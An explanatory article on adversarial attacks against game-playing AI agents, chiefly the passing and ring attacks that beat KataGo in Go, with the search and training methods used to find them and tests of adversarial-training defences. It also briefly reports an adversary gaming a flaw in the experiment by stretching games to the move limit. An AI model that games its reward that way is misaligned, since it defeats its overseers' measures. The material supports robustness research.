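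In the strangest attack, the player lured the computer-controlled soldiers that normally march towards the enemy. Each new group chased the player around the map until there were dozens of them, and eventually the bot's defensive tower fell. Another used two items that made the player faster than the bot early on, allowing a quick first kill. The third relied on landing a difficult spell at the start of the game, and only a few very highly rated players managed it, so it looks more like superior skill than a trick.

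OpenAI Five, which controlled a whole team, lost 2–0 to professionals at The International in August 2018 (The Register, *Game over, machines*, 2018). *The International 2018 results* (OpenAI, 2018) attributes the loss to too little training, bugs and some remaining hand-written logic. These are ordinary reasons to lose, so the match revealed little about hidden weaknesses.

By April 2019, OpenAI Five had beaten the Dota 2 world champions in two straight games. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a long weekend, saying it had known that its one-on-one bot was exploitable but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 42 losses, a win rate of 99.4%. According to GamesBeat, humans needed 459 games to get their first win.

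One team won 10 of those 42 games, and three others won three in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, the chance of winning a given three games in a row would be about one in five million. So either these teams were far better than most entrants or they had found a way to win that they could repeat, but the win counts don't show which.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, also lost to a repeated manoeuvre. It had won all ten of its games against two professionals, but in January 2019 a newer version lost a live game to one of them, Grzegorz Komincz. He kept dropping a small force into AlphaStar's base and withdrawing it, which drew AlphaStar's army home each time.

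Letting the public play against an agent requires few resources from the developer and can uncover strategies that no test script would contain. But most people play to win or improve, and they stick to moves that make sense to them. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its worst weaknesses until a trained adversary found them.

### Training an opponent to win

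Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to automate the search for an exploit. Their adversary can observe the victim's moves but not its weights, and it can play unlimited practice games.

The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They used proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that raises, in small steps, the probability of actions that led to good results. An adversary was rewarded for winning and penalised for losing or drawing, but got no reward for standing, running or kicking well.

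In the running game, a normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, and the adversary stopped it 86% of the time. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper didn't stand up either.

In humanoid wrestling, a player that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over 88% of the time while trying to tackle it. Against two other wrestlers, the adversary won 62% and 45% of its games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

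To find out how lying down could beat a runner, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it won 99% of its games against the adversary. Blinding would not have helped if the adversary had been physically obstructing the runner, so the sight of the adversary's body was making the runner fall.

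Gleave and colleagues then recorded the activations inside the victims' networks, the 128 numbers that the hidden layers produce at each step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent and used it to estimate how probable the activations from other games were. Activations were least probable in games against the adversary, but they were only slightly more probable against the randomly moving opponent, which hardly ever won in running or wrestling. Unusual activations may be a useful warning sign, but they aren't enough to make an agent lose.

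Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims were easier to attack when they observed more of the opponent's body. The wrestling results fit this idea, since the adversary did much worse when both players had four-legged bodies, where the victim observed 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints, than when both had humanoid bodies, where it observed 24. But four-legged robots may be harder to knock over, so this comparison can't confirm the idea.

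Researchers have since varied the method. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* uses language models and tries to identify the most critical moments to attack. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks through a third party rather than the victim's opponent. Samvelyan skips training and searches for a diverse set of situations in which agents do badly.

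### Searching with the victim's own network

An adversary learns little if it never wins, which is a serious problem in Go because a network with random weights will lose almost every game against a strong program. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against a weak, early version of KataGo. When the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually they increased KataGo's visits, the number of positions it searches per move. The longer of their two training schedules had 28 stages and ended at 131,072 visits. The adversary's network also learned to predict details such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

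This was called victim-play because the adversary played each game against a frozen victim instead of a copy of itself. The network learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn, since the aim was to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

The adversary also looked ahead, which required a change to ordinary tree search. A self-play program searches as if its opponent would choose the same replies it would. This misjudges moves when the opponent has a blind spot that the program doesn't share. Suppose a trap loses (−1) to the correct reply and wins (+1) against anything else. An ordinary search rates it at −1. If the victim's network gives the correct reply only 5% of the time, the trap is worth $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$.

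The sampling variant of the search takes the victim's replies from the victim's network:

1. Start from the current position.
2. When it is the adversary's turn, choose the move $c$ with the highest value of $$Q(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}.$$ Here $Q(c)$ is the average result the search expects after the move, $P(c)$ is the probability the adversary's network gives it, and $k$ is a constant. $N$ and $n(c)$ count the positions examined so far from the current point and after the move. The second term makes the search try moves it has neglected.
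3. When it is the victim's turn, run the victim's network on the position and draw a move from its probabilities.
4. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree, evaluate it and update the averages. Only the adversary's turns and finished games count towards them.
5. Repeat until the search has used its budget, typically 600 visits, and then choose a move, favouring those it examined most.

The sampling variant predicts the victim perfectly if the victim plays straight from its network, but underestimates a victim that also searches. The recursive variant fixes this by running the victim's entire search whenever it is the victim's turn. The prediction is still not exact, because the victim's search has some randomness, and the computation grows in proportion to the victim's search budget. If the adversary examines 600 positions and the victim 4,096, a single move needs about 2.5 million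 network evaluations.

The extra accuracy sometimes helped a lot. One adversary was trained only against victims that didn't search. When KataGo had eight visits per move, this adversary won 15% of its games with sampling and 88% with the recursive search. When KataGo had 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with the recursive search.

Training the strongest adversary took 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had, but the later games took a lot of computation because the victim was searching so deeply. A simpler adversary took only 20 processor-days to train.

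Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method, approximate best response, that also works in games with hidden information. In poker, it calculates how likely each of the opponent's possible hands is, as local best response does, and draws one. It searches as if the opponent held that hand, then repeats the process with a new draw. It never uses the opponent's actual cards, because a real player could not see them.

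In small games, the method's estimates can be checked against the exact exploitability. A random player's true exploitability in Leduc poker is 4.74, and the method measured 4.72 when it stored a separate entry for every situation. With a neural network it measured only 4.07, and against a trained agent it found 93% of the true value.

In a larger game, no-limit hold'em with four betting actions, the more effective attack depended on the player being attacked. Against a player that acts at random, approximate best response found 99% of the exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a player that always calls, approximate best response found 69% and local best response found 99%, because local best response assumes that its opponent will just call, which was true of this player.

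General methods also need a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, an exact calculation takes 30 microseconds and approximate best response takes 150 seconds, about five million times as long. For the large board games, approximate best response used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. But no one can do the exact calculation for Go, and approximate best response found a way to beat a strong Go agent.

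### Rebuilding an opponent from its games

An attacker usually can't get access to an online opponent's network. Wang and colleagues suggest training a substitute on the victim's moves, but they note that earlier researchers needed tens of millions of steps to imitate simulated robots, and they expect Go to take many more. If the opponent is an ordinary program, an attacker can instead try to work out its rules and write them as code.

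*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this. The test used 75 hidden programs, 15 for each of five games: poker, a snake game, a territory game and two robot-combat games. Other language models had written programs for tournaments, and these 75 were among the strongest of those that passed a series of checks.

The model under test worked in five rounds. In each, it watched the hidden program play 20 games and could write up to five opponents to see how the program reacted. It could not place the program in a situation of its choice, so it had to design an opponent that would lead the game there. It then submitted code meant to make the same moves as the program.

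The score depended on the average distance $D$ between the submitted code's actions and the real ones, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. Betting 90 chips instead of 100 is a small error, while folding is a large one. If a simple starter program has distance $D_0$ and the best of the five submissions has $D_{\min}$, the model has closed

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

of the gap. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72%. Counting the best submission flatters them somewhat, because for 16% to 55% of the hidden programs, depending on the model, the final version was worse than an earlier one.

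The hidden program's playing strength had almost no relation to how hard it was to copy, and watching it play was often enough. Writing test opponents helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average benefit was close to zero for the two weaker models in that comparison. GPT-5 wrote a careful opponent that would survive long enough to produce varied situations, whereas a smaller model often submitted one that stood still. The cheapest useful result closed about half the gap and cost six cents per program. With better tools and more time to reason, GPT-5.5 reduced its average distance from 0.15 to 0.08.

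Rahmani and colleagues then asked five models to write programs that would beat 20 of the hidden programs. Every model won more often with the reconstructed code than with no information and most often with the true source code, and the weakest models gained the most.

That last result may have occurred because the code revealed mistakes to exploit, or because it gave a weak programmer a decent program to build on. A fairer comparison would also give the models the code of an equally strong but unrelated program.

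A reconstruction is also least reliable in the unusual situations that an attacker most needs it to predict. Rahmani and colleagues measured accuracy in situations that came up in ordinary games, and warn that rare or deliberately created ones may matter much more. Two programs can behave identically in every observed game but differ completely when someone places a stone in the far corner, so the attacker still has to try the attack on the real opponent. The hidden programs in their tests were also fixed and did nothing to mislead an observer.

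### When an attack finds nothing

Suppose an attack produces a strategy $\hat\sigma$. The worst possible opponent is at least as bad for the agent as this one, so

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) \;\ge\; v^* - v(\pi,\hat\sigma).$$

A successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability, subject to statistical error. If two players swap seats in a game without draws, and a win scores 1 and a loss -1, the average minimax value is 0. An adversary that wins 86% of games scores 0.72 on average, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.72. A better adversary might raise this bound.

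If the attack fails, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the inequality adds nothing because exploitability is never negative. A failed attack gives no upper bound, however long it ran. An upper bound would require an exact calculation, as in Leduc, or a proof that covers every opponent strategy.

Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem in chess. Their method learned to beat an agent trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not one trained on 100,000 or more, and repeat runs gave similar results. Yet even at its strongest, the agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so Stockfish at full strength would almost certainly have defeated it. The attack probably failed because it started from random play and never won a game to learn from.

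An adversary's win rate can also stay low while its attack improves. During Wang and colleagues' long training run, the adversary kept losing to KataGo at 4,096 visits, but by gradually smaller margins, before its win rate rose sharply. Someone who had stopped the run earlier and looked only at wins would have concluded that KataGo was safe.

Testers can learn more from a failed attack if they first run the attack on an agent with a known weakness. For example, Timbers and colleagues' success against the less-trained chess agent showed that their code worked. They also found that their Go agent took significantly longer to exploit when it was given more search. If testers report how much training an attack used and whether its losses were still shrinking at the end, others can at least see how hard they tried.

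## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak, strange play?

Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries against the Go program KataGo. The first gets KataGo to end the game too early. The second gets it to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Both play so badly that a beginner can beat them.

### A few rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, but a group of fifty stones may have only two, which leaves it two moves from capture.

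A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Players usually make a group alive by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Good players usually leave dead stones there, since capturing them early gains nothing.

A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. In these experiments, White also got 6.5 points for moving second.

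Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. The computer rules in these experiments don't include that step. Under them, a dead stone stays on the board unless the stones around it would be safe even if their owner passed on every turn. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player, so one dead stone can cancel a hundred points of territory.

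### Tricked into passing

The first adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest. KataGo soon controls nearly everything, and any human player would call the scattered stones dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary gets points for its corner, but much of KataGo's territory doesn't count because the scattered stones are still in it.

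This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest reliably rated KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training the network.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. Passing would be reasonable with that lead, but KataGo was actually one move from losing by 86 points. A neural network can score these positions accurately. Near the end of the game, the adversary's own network was typically wrong by less than 2 points, compared with about 223 for KataGo.

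Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that KataGo lost on a technicality by arguing that it lost under the rules it was set to play. The network receives those rules as part of its input, and they were at least as common in its training as any other set. In a game between people, the players would remove the stray stones and KataGo would win easily. KataGo has optional features that make it pass earlier, as people do, but they were switched off.

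That answers the objection that the test was unfair, but the attack is still weak evidence about superhuman play, because the network without search is only about as strong as a weak professional. KataGo stopped losing to this adversary once it searched 32 positions per move.

Wang and colleagues therefore patched KataGo and attacked it again. The patch prevents KataGo from passing until its only legal moves left are inside territory it cannot lose. The passing adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games. The patched program was about as strong as the original. It won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move.

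The patch introduces a weakness because it can force the program to play when it should pass. In some shared areas, whoever plays first loses stones, so neither player should move there. In one example, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version moved and would have lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, but it beat only the patched version.

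### Capturing a ring

The second adversary, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into surrounding a small group with stones that link up into a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, and KataGo loses too many points to recover. This attack doesn't rely on passing.

| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
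| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary searched only 600 positions per move. Its success against the original KataGo shows that the patch did not create the weakness. The last two results are less precise, since a 72% win rate over 50 games is consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 83%. But KataGo is probably superhuman from about 128 visits per move, and ten million visits take over an hour on good home hardware.

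After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture but often didn't. This group was only sometimes a ring. This beat KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps on, the adversary mostly used rings, and it needed nearly 500 million steps before it beat KataGo consistently when KataGo used strong search.

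An early, much weaker KataGo network resisted the 220-million-step trick better than the strongest one. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the big group. The strongest network had learned not to waste moves on groups that looked safe.

### One game, move by move

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, describes a typical game. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player (6 dan) on the team, analyzed it. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits against a slightly earlier version of the adversary.

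- **Move 9.** The adversary has opened with poor, unusual moves. KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
- **Move 20.** The adversary starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the square is dead. Elsewhere the adversary stays close to the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
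- **Move 74.** The adversary begins to use the dead stones as the inside of a trap. Over more than a hundred moves, it slowly surrounds the black stones around them, which have joined up into a ring.
- **Move 189.** Until this move KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that someone who had played for a few months might have found the right reply. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape.

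The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture. In another game, at 4,096 visits, the estimate fell from 91% or higher to below 1% three times between moves 248 and 272. The adversary captured the group on the move after the third drop.

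When the trap fails, the adversary usually loses by a huge margin because it has given away most of the board. Pelrine looked at ten of the adversary's losses. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or a move later but let it escape, sometimes because it had predicted KataGo's replies without accounting for KataGo's search. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. It may have detected the threat, but the same moves would also have made sense for finishing a won game.

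### Other programs and human players

An attack that depended on KataGo's quirks should fail against other programs. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without retraining it, against two programs that they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary's search also still predicted KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted what its new opponents would play.

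Pelrine had much more success. The team's *Human games* describes how he studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On the online server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available, a modified KataGo run by someone outside the team. In the one loss, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

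He then gave the same bot a head start of nine stones and still won. A top professional with nine extra stones would beat almost any opponent, human or machine. The head start helped the bot less than it would have helped a person, because a player using the ring attack gives up most of the board anyway.

Pelrine's wins show that a general strategy can exploit the weakness. He had to adapt it to each game, which would be impossible if it depended on an exact sequence of moves or on calculations inside KataGo's network. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

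Both adversaries are poor Go players. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat the ring adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by 253.5 and 314.5. The public also played the ring adversary on KGS for a month, and over more than 2,300 games it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly novice level. It modelled these opponents as KataGo, which must have hurt its play somewhat. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the ring adversary was also weak against some other versions of KataGo.

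### What goes wrong inside the network?

KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks the network has learned a method of judging groups that fails when a group loops back on itself. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore crosses the board one step per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

A simple way to count a group's liberties in such a network is to pass running totals along its stones. Suppose stone $i$ has $\ell_i$ liberties of its own. If $m_t(i)$ is the total that has reached it from one side after $t$ steps, then

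$$m_{t+1}(i) = \ell_i + m_t(i-1).$$

In a line of 20 stones, the first stone receives no total from another stone, so the totals stop growing after 20 steps. If the line has 3 liberties, the last stone ends up with a total of 3. If the two ends are joined, the first stone receives the last one's total, adds to it and passes it on. Every stone then has a total of 3 after 20 steps, 6 after 40 and 9 after 60. The group has 3 liberties and is in serious danger, but the count makes it look safe.

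A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu points out that human programmers also make the mistake of leaving this out. Code that traverses a network of connected points is shorter without a record of the points already visited, and it works as long as the network has no loops.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, suggests that the network might recount eyes as well as liberties on each trip round the ring. Hand-written code already supplies liberty counts to KataGo's network, so a bad liberty count is unlikely to be the whole problem. The error may lie in a broader judgement of whether the group will survive.

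There is strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error. When Wu edited positions so that the outer group still surrounded the inner one but no longer closed on itself, KataGo stopped misjudging them. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in a position from a real game by changing the colour of one stone. This altered the score by at most a point and left the best moves and every group's fate the same, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently.

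The size of the ring also seems to matter. Wu expects small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, to cause no trouble, because a few network layers can cover them and they come up often. Consistent with this, the adversary built rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on matching positions with and without a ring. The clearest differences were in a few channels of layer 26. The same channels changed when KataGo trained on ring positions, but not when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken. This links the channels to rings but doesn't show what they calculate. The retrained network also began to differ in earlier layers, especially around layer 21, so layer 26 may only be passing on an earlier mistake.

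Nobody has yet extracted the faulty counting method from the network. Wu is more than 70% confident that his explanation, or something close to it, is right.

### Too few examples, or the wrong kind of network?

According to Wu, the programs lose because large rings are rare in training and hard for convolutional networks to evaluate. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

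KataGo trained on about 57 million games, so if only 0.1% of them contained rings, that would still be 57,000 games. The network may well have seen plenty of rings, but learning a better method would improve its results very little when a simpler one is right in over 99.9% of games. Many rings are also alive for other reasons, and in those cases the simpler method still gives the right answer.

A change to KataGo's training supports the rarity explanation. From December 2022, a small fraction of its self-play games, well under 1%, started from positions with rings already on the board. Within two months, Wu saw the network's predictions change dramatically for many such positions, although they improved more slowly for some kinds of ring than for others. The convolutional network could therefore learn to judge at least some rings once it had enough examples, though this does not establish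 how well the training works as a defence.

The evidence that convolutions cause the mistake is weaker. Wu checked ELF, Leela Zero and MiniGo by hand, and all three badly misjudged rings. But these programs share a training method as well as a type of network, so either could be responsible. The team later trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which any two parts of the board can exchange information directly. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this program was still vulnerable to the original ring attack. So convolutions aren't necessary for the mistake, though they may make it easier to learn.

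Go programs had other known blind spots. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening a group and the other keeps escaping, and the sequence can zigzag across the whole board. Beginners learn ladders early, but programs often misjudged who would win because the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. KataGo's developers fixed this by adding a hand-written ladder checker, and they also added a large collection of variations for one very complicated opening. These repairs worked because the developers knew exactly what was wrong. A couple of years before the attack, Wu had noticed that ELF and Leela Zero misjudged rings, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce rings in game after game.

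### Why more search helps only partly

The network's mistakes matter because the search stops long before the end of the game and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network still rates the ring as safe two moves before its capture, the search has to get almost to the capture to detect the danger. The network also determines which moves the search examines most, and it is unlikely to favour moves that rescue a group it rates as safe.

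To measure the benefit of search, Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With more search, KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. This is better evidence than the falling win rates alone because the rings were already on the board in these positions. Over full games, a program that searches more might win more often simply because it builds fewer rings.

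However, the adversary learned to set deeper traps as it trained against stronger search. The researchers compared 25 of its wins over KataGo at low search with 25 at ten million visits. On average, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came 6.4 moves beforehand in the low-search games and 8.4 moves beforehand in the high-search games. The two extra moves matter because each one multiplies the number of sequences to search. The positions in the high-search games also looked more complicated to Pelrine.

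In a further test, the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. It chose a losing move every time. A billion visits is about a hundred times more search than programs use in typical tournaments against each other, so faster computers won't solve the problem soon.

A board that the team built by hand shows a related difficulty. Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by connecting them. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any pair. A beginner could follow this rule, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. Black has to answer every threat correctly over a long sequence, and one mistake loses the game. If there were 20 threats, a 2.5% chance of error at each would be enough to lose 40% of games. This board would never come up in a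 real game, so the loss rate doesn't measure how often KataGo fails in practice.

### Does "superhuman" still fit?

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. They based this on a chain of matches between programs, starting with one that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The calculation assumes that wins don't form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but their adversary creates one.

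The rating is still a reasonable summary of how KataGo does against people who play ordinary Go, but it can't predict the result against someone who knows about the ring. The post that prompted Wu's explanation argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, a claim that Wu and others examined in the discussion below it. One commenter objected that the attack had taken a lot of computing to find. If someone queried a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a trap, the commenter argued, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten Carlsen.

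This is a fair point about who deserves credit for the discovery, but it is a weak defense of KataGo. Pelrine needed no computer during his games, and anyone can now learn the method. Carlsen would also notice a trap after falling into it once or twice, while a program that isn't updated can lose to the same idea in every game. "Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's average strength against normal opponents, but it is wrong if it means that no human could reliably beat the versions Pelrine played.

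### The 2026 handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that Shin started with a two-stone advantage. He lost the first game and won the next two, taking the last by 11.5 points on 21 July. In that game he had five hours plus a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

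Shin played sound Go that would also work against a human, rather than relying on a trick. He had said beforehand that he planned to avoid fights and take secure territory, and he did. At move 80 he launched an attack that built up a large area from the top of the board to the centre, and then he played safely to the end. Shin beats nearly everyone, but a player who used only the ring adversary's style would lose to novices.

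The result was still a surprise. KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals given two extra stones, and many observers thought even one win would be a good result for Shin. But the handicap was large. Shin began the last game with an estimated 18.5-point lead and 99% chance of winning. If that lead is comparable with the final score, KataGo made up about 7 points before the game ended.

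PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had beaten it more than three years earlier without any handicap. Shin showed how close the best human play can come to KataGo's with a two-stone start, whereas Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won because the bot misjudged one kind of group.

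### Do current networks still misjudge rings?

KataGo has improved a great deal since these experiments. Its training page lists a strongest network from April 2026, and the current run has produced over 95 million training games. But the ratings on that page come only from games between KataGo networks. If all the networks misjudge the same rings of stones and none tries to build one, the weakness won't affect the ratings.

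Training on ring positions has helped but had not solved the problem by the end of 2023. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a retuned adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions that work on blind spots continued through 2025. It also warns that neural networks in general, especially those with few layers, are weak at judging very large groups and races to capture.

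In 2026 KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis that uses these networks, describes them in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results for rings. The earlier vision transformer's failure suggests that the new design alone won't fix the problem. But the earlier program was slightly below superhuman strength even with 32,768 visits, so the new networks could well do better.

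It is therefore unclear how often the 2026 networks misjudge rings. An easy first step would be to test them on the paired positions from the original experiments, since a sound network should rate the two boards in each pair almost equally. But a good result would only show that the networks judge those particular rings correctly. Researchers would have to train a new adversary against the new networks to find out whether an opponent could still build a ring that fools them.

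## Do defences hold against an opponent who adapts to them?

The obvious repair for a known weakness is adversarial training, in which the agent practises against the adversary or from positions the adversary has produced. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that agents resisted attacks better after this kind of retraining. But the attacker can retrain too, so a fair test requires freezing the repaired agent and training a new adversary against it.

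Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs this way. Go should be a favourable case for defence. The programs already play far better than people, the adversary can only make legal moves, and a perfect player would be both the strongest and the most robust, so strength and robustness need not conflict. The researchers also knew what to defend against, since the ring attack on KataGo was already public. A novice can learn in a minute to counter it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

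### Three measures of robustness

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, so Tseng and colleagues use other measures. One is whether an opponent can make the program lose through blunders that a person would avoid. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) define a precise test for this in a longer version of the paper. An observer who knows how the game will go chooses moments at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if the person, without the observer's knowledge, can reliably and deliberately do much better. Accidental success doesn't count because some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which can happen to stop an attack. They would lose this protection as they improved.

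Robustness can also mean that a successful attack takes a lot of training. The measure is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more search per move than the program does. Experiments can only give an upper limit on this amount, because an attack that needs less computation may exist. Repeating the program's own training produces an opponent that wins about half its games against the program, so winning half the time can never require more computation than training the program did.

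The remaining measure, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, is how well extra search repairs the weakness. They compare two curves, one for the program playing the adversary and one for the program playing a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If the program needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, extra search is a poor way to repair the weakness.

### Training on the attack's positions

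From December 2022, KataGo started a small share of its self-play games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and a few tenths of a percent later. After a year of this training, the original adversary no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the defended program, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, and it won 92% of its games. The retrained adversary still won with rings, in a slightly different form.

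Deeper search helped KataGo. One retrained adversary won 65% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when KataGo used 65,536. The adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had stopped many of the other shapes from working.

Another attack, called the "gift" attack, doesn't involve rings. Go rules usually forbid a move that repeats an earlier position, since players could otherwise capture and recapture forever. In the gift attack, KataGo places two stones where the adversary can take them. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but here that would illegally repeat an earlier position. The adversary then saves a group that should have died. KataGo gains nothing by offering the stones, and it does so even though its network's input includes the moves that this rule forbids.

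The gift adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as that network. A game on the team's web page *Positional adversarial training* shows how slowly the trap can develop. By move 24, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept offering them. At move 344 the gift brought a large dead group back to life, and at move 366 the same thing on the left side decided the game. The weakness was probably not new, because KataGo's developer later found that older networks also misjudged such positions.

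During training, the gift adversary had also exploited a flaw in the experiment. Games ended after about 900 moves, and whoever was ahead on the board won. The adversary learned to prolong games with long fights of capture and recapture, until 59% of them reached the limit. Tseng and colleagues first counted these games as losses for the adversary, which reduced the share to 22%, and then penalised them more heavily than any ordinary loss, which reduced it to zero.

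KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

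Kellin Pelrine, the team's strong Go player, tried to copy all three attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked when KataGo didn't search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The first retrained ring attack worked at 512 visits, but only after more than 20 failures. The larger ring was easier, and he won with it at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

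A defence against one attack leaves a network open to the next, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of defence and attack, starting from a 2022 KataGo network that had not trained on rings. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results levelled off, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

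In every round, the defending agent soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data. However, it rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent played terrible Go.

The ninth adversary was trained against the final version of KataGo, which was not trained against it in return. This adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much computation as the whole defence.

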